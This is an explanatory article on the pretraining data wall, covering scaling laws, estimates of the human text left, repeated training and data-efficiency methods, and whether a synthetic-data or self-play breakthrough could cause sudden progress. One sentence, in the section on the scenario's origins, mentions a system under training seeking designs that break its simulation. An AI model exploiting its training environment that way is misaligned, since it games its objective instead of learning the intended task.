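# The pretraining data wall and a sudden synthetic-data or self-play breakthrough

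## What is the scenario, and what has to be true for it to happen?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people wrote. The supply of such text grows slowly, while the computing power that companies use for training has multiplied within a few years. The data wall is the point at which developers run out of new human writing good enough to train on. In this scenario, progress slows at the data wall, but companies keep building data centres. Then somebody finds a new way to make training data, perhaps by having models write it or set each other problems. Because the chips are already in place, several years of ordinary progress happen in a few months.

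How believable this is depends on how text and computing power combine in training, which researchers have measured in some detail.

### Text, compute and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, strings of characters that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. For example, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through a very large body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a higher probability.

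Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A loss of 1.8 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in six, and a loss of zero would mean that it gave every correct token a probability of one.

Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, so the total compute for D tokens is C ≈ 6ND.

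Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the penalty for having seen only a limited sample of text, and only more text shrinks it. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The published values were somewhat off because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated them in *Chinchilla Scaling* from data they read off one of the original charts, and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

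Since compute is proportional to N times D, a developer with a fixed budget who wants a model one per cent larger has to train it on about one per cent less text. The split is best when such a trade no longer lowers the loss. Because α and β are nearly equal, model size and text should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text, at a ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter.

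Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. This used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Under the re-estimated constants, the two models differ in loss by less than 0.03, so a difference of a few hundredths in loss can accompany a difference of several points on the exam.

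Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that most new compute should go into larger models, so a thousandfold increase in compute would require only six or seven times as much text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 result, it would require about thirty times as much. The current concern about a data wall comes largely from that correction. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 70% of the roughly 300 trillion that Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated for the whole usable stock of public human text.

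If the amount of training text stops growing, B/D^β stays constant however large the model becomes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls such a model data-limited. The table starts from Chinchilla, whose loss is about 0.157 above the floor E, and applies the formula with the re-estimated constants.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss above E if text grows with the model | Loss above E if text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens | Compute that would do as well with growing text |
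|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.104 | 0.112 | about 7 times |
| 100 times | 0.069 | 0.092 | about 20 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.046 | 0.083 | about 36 times |

The shortage has little effect at first, but by the last row a thousandfold increase in compute achieves only what a 36-fold increase would have achieved with enough text. These numbers are rough and probably too pessimistic. They apply the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. They also assume that all the extra compute goes into model size, which is the crudest way to use it. Hoffmann and colleagues never showed a model the same text twice, so their formula can't be used to estimate how much repeating text would help.

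### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is compute that already exists but yields little until a missing input arrives. If a bakery keeps buying ovens while its flour deliveries stay the same, the new ovens add almost nothing to the day's bread. When a second mill opens, output jumps within days because the ovens are already in place.

People use "compute overhang" in several ways, so one forum post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, recommended dropping the term or defining it every time. The post's preferred definition is that there is an overhang to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has written the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* is closest to the bakery example, since it describes new algorithms that use existing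 computing power far more efficiently than before.

What counts as a precedent depends on which meaning is used. Training compute rose from about 4×10^21 to 3×10^23 FLOP in roughly a year between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls this an overhang because OpenAI went from a smaller experiment to filling an entire data centre. That jump required a decision to spend the money, whereas in the data wall scenario the money has already been spent and developers lack training material.

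### Where the idea came from

Donald Hobson posted an early version of this scenario, *A Data limited future* (Hobson, 2022), on the forum LessWrong in August 2022, a few months after the Chinchilla result. He imagined that deep learning could do anything for which there was enough data, and not much else. Language models would get better, "but not that much better", because they were already using most of the good text. They would not make breakthroughs in AI research, because there are too few examples of people making breakthroughs to learn from. Much of this is now out of date, but the forecast's basic outline has lasted: an equilibrium, possibly longer than a decade, that ends when someone invents or stumbles on a much more data-efficient algorithm.

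The first reply to the post objected that self-play, in which a system generates its own opponents or problems, supplies unlimited data. Another commenter answered that this is true only for things one can efficiently simulate or practise on. Hobson added that a system under training will look for designs that break the simulation, whereas a human engineer would try to keep it accurate. He did think formal mathematical proof was a fairly good fit for self-play. His post describes a plateau and an escape from it, but it includes no build-up of compute and gives no reason why the escape should be especially fast.

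In a long essay published in June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expected training clusters to cost tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, but warned that a shortage of training data could stall progress. He wrote that Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, contained about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating text helps only up to a point. Without new methods, he wrote, "despite the massive investments, we'd plateau."

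He then gave reasons to expect something new. A model in pretraining skims a mathematics textbook once, at great speed, while a student reads two pages, thinks, tries a problem, fails and tries again. Researchers are trying to give models something like the student's way of learning through synthetic data (training material that a model writes or rewrites), self-play, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. His precedent was AlphaGo, which learned to beat the world's best Go players by first imitating expert human games and then playing millions of games against itself. He also suggested that a solution might do more than restore the old trend, because much of the internet is junk and a model trained with GPT-4's compute on only excellent material could be far more capable than GPT-4.

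Aschenbrenner's passage is more cautious than its reputation. He says that data constraints widen the error bars in both directions. He sees "a very real chance things stall out", but also thinks it is a reasonable guess that the labs will solve the problem and perhaps gain hugely from doing so. He presents the stall and the gain as alternatives, whereas this scenario requires a stall followed by a gain, which is more than he claimed.

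Aschenbrenner also expected the laboratories' methods to diverge. Until recently they had published their methods and so did much the same thing, but the important ideas were becoming secret. One company might therefore make the jump while the rest of the industry, including other frontier laboratories, stayed stuck at the wall. The secrecy also leaves outsiders with little evidence of whether a company has a solution. *The Data Wall is Important*, a forum post that builds on Aschenbrenner's passage, points out that company leaders would sound confident either way, because they need investors.

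Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made the idea famous in December 2024. He told NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters). He said that compute keeps growing but data does not, "because we have but one internet." He spoke amid reports that larger models had disappointed their makers. According to the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he compared data to fossil fuel and listed agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as things people were trying next. He said that working out what synthetic data means was a big challenge. He predicted the end of one method, but did not predict a period of stagnation or a sudden recovery.

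### The four conditions

Put together, the scenario needs four things to be true.

1. Human text of useful quality stops growing, and nothing replaces it gradually.
2. Companies keep building compute and find no equally good use for it.
3. Someone finds an unlocking method, meaning a new way of producing training signal that makes the low-value compute useful.
4. The method works at full scale soon after its discovery.

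The first condition requires more than text running out; the shortage must also leave a gap that developers don't fill gradually. If they make up the shortfall a little each year, with better filtering, some rewritten text and somewhat more efficient training, there is no gap for a sudden breakthrough to close. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points to one such route, since software progress consists of getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so ordinary progress already eases the shortage.

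The scenario requires a surplus of computing power, but investors may stop paying for chips if returns fall for several years. So the plateau has to last long enough for the surplus to build up, and investors have to stay hopeful throughout. A surge of spending just before the wall would also work, since data centres ordered then would open later.

An unlocking method is enough for progress, but the progress is sudden only if the fourth condition also holds. A technique that works on a small model might need years of tuning, many hand-built tasks, or a different kind of data centre. Progress would then depend on the speed of that work, however many chips were available. Aschenbrenner, who is optimistic about a solution, writes that getting the details right in deep learning usually takes much effort and many failed projects. That gives some reason to expect eventual success, but also to doubt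 that it will come all at once.

### Idle chips and badly used chips

The scenario has a strong form and a weak form, which differ in what the surplus chips are doing before the new method arrives. In the strong form they sit idle, so the whole surplus is available immediately and the jump can be very large. The chips seem unlikely to stay idle for long, because a data centre with no useful training run can still serve customers or run experiments, and its owner has a strong incentive to use expensive hardware.

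In the weak form, the chips are busy but yield low returns. They train models too large for the available text, go over the same text again, or run experiments barely worth the electricity, so nothing looks wrong from outside. When a better method appears, the owner moves the chips to it, and the gain depends on how much more valuable the new use is than the old one. Most of the later evidence bears on this version because it concerns what extra compute achieves when text is scarce, and extra compute usually still achieves something.

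In the last row of the table, a thousandfold increase in compute achieves only what a 36-fold increase would with enough data. A method that supplied as much good training data as the model could use would therefore raise effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) by a factor of about 27 without any new chips. The factor would be smaller if the owner of the compute had already found better uses for the surplus than training an oversized model.

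## How much human text is left, and has it run out?

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. In 2022 its researchers forecast that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. Two years later Villalobos and colleagues raised the estimate of the supply and moved the date to about 2028. The 2022 forecast assumed that high-quality text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated works such as books and scientific papers, totaling about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated works, which raised the figure fivefold, as Epoch AI explains. Allowing for repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five, and further revisions are possible.

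### Counting the text

Nobody can count the web directly, so Villalobos and colleagues start from the size of Google's index, which they estimate at 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures give a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they simulate the uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of the interval's width comes from the page count, since the index could hold anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. They assume the total grows by 0 to 10% a year.

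They also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion across all years. They treat the total as an upper bound because it includes text on closed platforms that search engines can't reach.

From earlier filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues conclude that developers can use 10 to 40% of this web text for training after removing duplicates. They also count the gain from training on the same text several times. Earlier experiments put the maximum gain from repetition at between 3 and 15 times the original text, but Villalobos and colleagues cap it at 5 because higher values require very wasteful training. They estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes repetition, so the amount of distinct usable text is smaller, perhaps 50 to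 200 trillion tokens (10 to 40% of 510 trillion).

A recent training run can be used to check the quality adjustment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection prepared the data for Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. Excluding general non-English pages, these contained 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut that to 52.7 trillion, simple rules about length and format cut it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers trained to recognise good text cut it to 9.7 trillion. The rules and classifiers together kept about 18% of the deduplicated text, well inside the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. The run is a weaker check on the total amount of text, because Reflection used only part of Common Crawl, along with pages from commercial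 suppliers.

### When demand meets supply

The date also depends on how fast training sets grow. Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One extends the historical trend: across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had reached around 10 trillion tokens. The other starts from forecasts of compute. If developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, then C ≈ 6ND gives

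D = √(20C/6)

In the median projection, training datasets grow as large as the stock of human text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run of 5×10^28 FLOP would use about 410 trillion tokens, roughly the projected stock that year.

However, most developers don't train at 20 tokens per parameter. They often train a smaller model on extra text because it costs less to run. For a given amount of compute, using k times as many tokens per parameter takes √k times as much text. Training at five times the 20-token ratio takes about 2.2 times as much text, and the stock runs out in 2027. At a hundred times the ratio, it takes ten times as much, and the stock would have run out in 2025. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about ten times the ratio.

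### What developers have actually used

The table compares the 300-trillion-token stock with the training sets of some large open-weight models. The count for Llama 4 Scout includes images and video.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens | Compared with the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 2025 | 40 trillion | 13% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
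| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |
| Motif 3 | Motif | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |
| Beam | Reflection | 2026 | 23.8 trillion | 8% |

If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would have reached nearly 60 trillion by 2026. None of these comes close, and the two largest date from spring 2025. On this evidence, demand for training data is lower than forecast.

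But open-weight models are a poor guide to the largest training runs. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's model DeepSeek-V4-Pro (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, so its pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, some fifty times as much. By the formula above, a run of that size would need about 41 trillion tokens at the standard ratio and about 91 trillion at five times that ratio. Closed laboratories may already use far more text than any open developer reports. They may also be repeating text or building larger models, and outsiders can't tell which because these laboratories rarely publish their training sets.

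Epoch AI estimates that training compute has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, growth at that rate would bring a training run to 5×10^28 FLOP in the first half of 2028. Compute is therefore roughly on the forecast's schedule, even though the published training sets are not.

The amount of distinct human writing in a training run can be well below the published total, because that total can include repeated text and text that models have rewritten. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion of them were distinct. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of its model's corpus came from a public collection by the chip company NVIDIA, and part of that collection is text that models had rewritten. Developers often leave out such details. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of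 27 open-weight releases and found that developers gave the size of the training data in 23 cases, explained how they acquired it in only five, and never fully described the mix of subjects.

### What has changed since the forecast

Many publishers now block the crawlers that AI companies use to copy web pages, and some sell licences instead. This limits access to new writing more than old, because developers keep the copies they already have. Large public copies also exist, such as the 24-trillion-token web dataset that the start-up Essential AI released in 2025 (Import AI, 2025). The law is still unsettled. *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026) reports that an adviser to the European Union's highest court, whose opinion does not bind the court, considers training on press articles lawful, while a judge in São Paulo ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilian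 news.

People also write a smaller share of new web pages than they used to. Pew found in August 2026 that more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship, according to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026). These may include pages that people wrote with some AI help, so the share written entirely by machines is probably lower. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated pages because it worries that they would degrade its models. The web's growth is therefore a worse measure of new human text than it was when Villalobos and colleagues chose their range of 0 to 10%.

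Some human writing has moved off the public web. The programming forum Stack Overflow once received more than 200,000 new questions a month, but two years after ChatGPT's release it received fewer than 50,000, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Its most skilled contributors were also more likely to leave. Programmers now put their questions to chatbots, so the text goes to the companies that run them.

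Private text is plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). They estimate that using both would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand is growing so quickly. They also doubt that developers could use much of this text, because training on private messages would violate users' privacy, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and the data is split among rival companies.

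Villalobos and colleagues think images and video would add too little data to prevent a shortage. Counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, they estimate 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. Transcribing the speech would yield even less. Even if people talked at 150 words a minute throughout all of that video, the transcripts would come to about 140 trillion tokens, and much video has no speech. Developers do use this material, though. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, trained its model further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text.

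Paying people to write text at this scale is impractical. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

AI companies have instead been buying old books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article in the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体. The article reported that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. These purchases can't add much text, since a million different books of 100,000 words each come to about 125 billion tokens, or 0.4% of what DeepSeek used for its largest model. The buyers presumably want books because the writing is good and much of it isn't online.

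### Three meanings of "running out"

People who say text has run out may mean that developers have used all of it, that developers have used the best of it, or that training on more of it is no longer worth the cost.

Elon Musk made the broadest claim in January 2025, that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training", according to the software company SAP. The published evidence is against this for English. Reflection alone discarded more than 8 trillion tokens of English web text that had already passed its basic filters, and didn't use all the text it had kept in other languages. The claim does hold for some smaller languages. *Arkios* (2026) describes a bilingual English–Nepali model whose developers could find only about 4.18 billion unique tokens of Nepali, and who expect a larger model to improve mostly in English. Even Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web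 content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026).

There is better support for the view that developers have used most of the best public text. Reflection trained Beam on its code an average of 2.3 times and on its science and technical text 2.1 times, but on its general English web pages only 1.5 times. This much repetition suggests that Reflection had no more technical material of similar quality to add, and the purchases of old books also suggest a shortage. Still, the supply of good text depends partly on how well developers search for it. Reflection found that a widely used set of filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the technical web text it ended up using, about 1.8 trillion tokens. It also scanned large numbers of PDFs to recover text that ordinary web collections miss.

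Whether more text is worth training on depends on its quality and on the size of the run. Reflection sorted its English web text into twenty quality levels and tested how many to keep, repeating the retained text to fill the same training budget. Its smallest test models did best with only the top three levels, and its largest with the top six. For Beam itself, a much larger run, Reflection kept the top nine and trained on the best pages about twice, judging that repeating good pages would help more than adding pages from the lower levels.

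Adding good text also brings diminishing returns. With the re-estimated constants, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that training on 300 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion lowers a fixed-size model's loss by about 0.014. That is roughly half the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, and it takes ten times the compute.

The 2026 evidence therefore suggests that developers have used most of the best public text and that average web text often isn't worth adding, though scarce, well-written material still is. A sudden wall is less likely because larger training runs make somewhat worse text worth including, while better filters and more scanning keep adding some good text. The shortage should instead tighten over several years.

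## What can extra compute do when the text is fixed?

Developers who run short of new text still have their chips. They can keep pretraining on the text they have, with more passes and better methods, or they can use the chips for something else. They accumulate poorly used compute only if both options yield little.

### Reading the same text again

Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula treats every token as new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what happens when tokens repeat. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, and varied how often each one went over its text. From the results they fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would have done as much good:

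D′ = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Each repeat adds roughly one fifteenth less than the one before, and the formula sums these contributions. With four passes, R is 3 and the text counts 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)) = 3.7 times. With sixteen passes, R is 15 and the text counts 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 10.5 times. As R grows without limit, the exponential approaches zero and the count approaches 1 + 15 = 16.

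| Passes | Worth, in multiples of the text | Worth of the last pass, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 64 | 15.8 | 2% |
| No limit | 16 | 0% |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text. In a direct test, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

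If model size grows in proportion to training tokens, training on four times as many tokens uses sixteen times as much compute. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a sixteenfold increase takes about 20 months. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for repetition when they put the shortage at around 2028, so their date already includes this delay. Developers still had some room to repeat text more in 2026. Reflection, for example, repeated Beam's text far less than fourfold on average.

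Repetition also affects what a developer can gain from a larger model once its text has stopped growing. Muennighoff and colleagues gave model size a limit like the one on data: however many parameters a model has, it counts as at most 6.3 times the size that suits its distinct text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, later found that this limit mostly compensated for basic constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments and that fit their own runs badly. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the constants to those runs instead, the limit on model size practically disappeared.

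The table applies both versions to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. It uses Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and, for each compute budget, the best combination of model size and passes through the text. Each entry is the compute that would give an equally good result if the amount of text grew with the model.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | One pass, larger model | Repetition, with the 2023 limit on model size | Repetition, without that limit |
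|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | about 7 times | about 8 times | about 10 times |
| 100 times | about 20 times | about 40 times | about 80 times |
| 1,000 times | about 36 times | about 85 times | about 530 times |

In the last row, a new source of data would bring a further gain of only 2 to 12 times, compared with 27 times when the developer makes a single pass. But the figure of 530 is too optimistic because it assumes a very large model can train on the same text many times without harm.

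### When repetition does harm

A model trained too many times on the same text overfits, which means it starts to memorise that text and gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some of their runs but left it out of their formula, in which more passes can only lower the predicted loss.

Lovelace and colleagues put it back in. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, with up to sixteen passes. The simplest of their formulas adds one term to the familiar ones:

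L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

Here a repeated token counts in full as data, but every repeat also brings a penalty, which rises with the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. P measures how readily a given training method overfits. Another pass is worthwhile as long as it lowers the third term by more than it raises the fourth. Setting the two changes equal gives the best number of passes, 1 + R:

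(1 + R)^(1+β) = βB·U^(1−β) / (P·N)

With β at 0.37, doubling the model's size cuts the best number of passes by a factor of about 1.7. Past a certain compute budget, a developer therefore does better with a larger model and fewer passes.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each formula ranked best for 500 million distinct tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP. They compared the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The model from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had 700 million parameters, trained for ten passes over the data and reached a perplexity of 20.4. The model from Muennighoff and colleagues' formula had 950 million parameters, trained for seven passes and reached 19.3. The model from the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes and reached 17.7.

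Developers can also lower P. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, which makes memorising harder. Raising weight decay from the customary 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. By the equation above, that would allow about 2.4 times as many passes if nothing else changed.

Whether doubling the compute helped depended on weight decay, a setting that takes no extra compute to change. With 250 million distinct tokens and the usual weight decay, going from 5×10^18 to 10^19 FLOP slightly worsened perplexity, from 22.9 to 23.1. With strong weight decay, the same doubling improved it from 21.7 to 20.3.

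### Getting more out of each token

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss on a fixed text could go with unlimited compute. Hashimoto, a member of the group, explains in the lecture slides *Back to the future* that they made the study affordable by using a small text. Most of their models trained on the same 200 million tokens from the web, few enough that a university can afford to train far past the usual stopping point. They then extrapolated to the loss that each method would reach with unlimited compute.

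With the usual training method, extra compute soon stopped helping. Too many passes over the text raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss this method reached was about 3.75. With weight decay as much as 30 times stronger than usual, the loss fell steadily toward 3.43 as models grew.

Kim and colleagues got further with ensembles, in which they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns in the text, so the average can beat any one of them. Three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss than the 3.43 that a single model would reach at unlimited size. Kim and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of unlimited-sized models would reach 3.17.

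The customary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that result. This multiple is extrapolated over both the number of models and their size. The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times as much text. These gains come on top of what repetition achieves, because the customary method already included a well-chosen number of passes over the text. The extrapolated gain stayed above fivefold at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

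An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, since every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids much of that compute by training a single smaller model, the student, on the original text and text the ensemble generates. A student with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the gain from an ensemble of eight models of that size.

Kim and colleagues also tested a case closer to practice, in which they further trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of the gain comes from better training settings. Smaller batches and repeated data alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%. The 73-billion-token run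 used neither, so a fairer comparison would probably show a smaller gain.

Other methods seem to add less once models are trained with strong weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a second copy of each text with random tokens hidden. This had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much text.

The same experiments weakened the case for diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens rather than by always predicting the next one. Earlier studies had found that they learn much better from repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues found the same with the usual weight decay. At 257 million parameters, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The diffusion figure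 is an upper bound, so the two are roughly level, and most of diffusion's apparent advantage had come from a badly tuned baseline.

Xu and colleagues also question the shape of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Because it adds the penalty for a small model to the penalty for too little text, a given increase in text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. In their runs, more text helped large models more than small ones. They proposed a formula that links the two:

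L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here ρ sets how sharply the bottleneck shifts from model size to text. Fitted to runs on 100 to 300 million tokens, the formula predicted losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the older formula. So larger models lose more from a shortage of text. The new formula is still a doubtful guide to frontier models, because its fitted floor E is only about 0.31, which is implausibly low for human writing. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gave 1.82.

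### A contest with 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest in which everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. In the least restricted of its three tracks, entrants may use 64 NVIDIA H100 chips for a week. That is about 100,000 times the compute of a single pass with Nanochat, the small open-source training program the contest builds on. The first entry in late February 2026 had a loss of 3.402. An ensemble of eight models reached 3.264 a day later, and by 7 March the record was 3.126.

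*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, June 2026) took the idea further by getting many models out of a few training runs. The method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, and saves a copy of the model at the end of every cycle. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the previous one. The method then uses a small set of held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

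With a 1.8-billion-parameter model, one pass of ordinary training gave a loss of 3.80 and four passes gave 3.37. The new method reached 3.00 after 256 passes and 2.99 after 960. The first three repeats lowered the loss by 0.44, the next 252 passes and the new method together lowered it by 0.36, and the last 704 passes lowered it by less than 0.02.

Mandal and colleagues convert these losses into data efficiency relative to Nanochat. An ensemble of eight separately trained models was about 10 times as data-efficient, and the new method was about 12 times as efficient with the same 256 passes. Using 960 passes, nearly four times as many, raised this by only 7 or 8%, to 12.9 times. The best results also come from running more than a hundred saved copies for every token, although a much smaller selection keeps most of the gain.

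### How far the small results carry

The table shows how much further each group made the same text go.

| Work | Distinct tokens | Largest model | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | up to 178 billion | 8.7 billion parameters | at most 16 times | a single pass |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million to 1.6 billion | 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 times trained, 5.17 extrapolated | customary repetition |
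| Xu and colleagues | 100 to 400 million | 1.4 billion parameters | about 1.3 times | strong weight decay |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | 1.8 billion parameters | 12.9 times | Nanochat |

Each gain is measured against a different baseline, so multiplying them would count some improvements twice. At this small scale, the best methods of 2025 and 2026 are four or five times as data-efficient as the usual practice of repeating the text, and about thirteen times as data-efficient as Nanochat's standard training.

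DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens, 330,000 times the contest's allowance. Other recent studies have also been far smaller in scale than DeepSeek's training run. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares repetition with paraphrased text using up to 30 billion fresh tokens. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tests another way of deriving new text from existing text, using models with up to 2 billion parameters.

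Gains from training on artificial data can vanish as the amount of real text grows. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested training a model on artificial patterns, such as correctly nested brackets, before it sees real text. This extra training helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the advantage was gone at 1 billion. With total compute held fixed, repeating the 100 million real tokens gave a lower loss than any of the artificial data tested.

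Kim and colleagues' gain is more encouraging because it held steady from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, though their largest training set is about 20,000 times smaller than DeepSeek's. In Lovelace and colleagues' simplest formula, if the model and the amount of distinct text grow in proportion, the penalty for each repeat stays the same while the benefit shrinks, so fewer passes are worthwhile at larger scale. They don't know whether their fit holds for frontier models.

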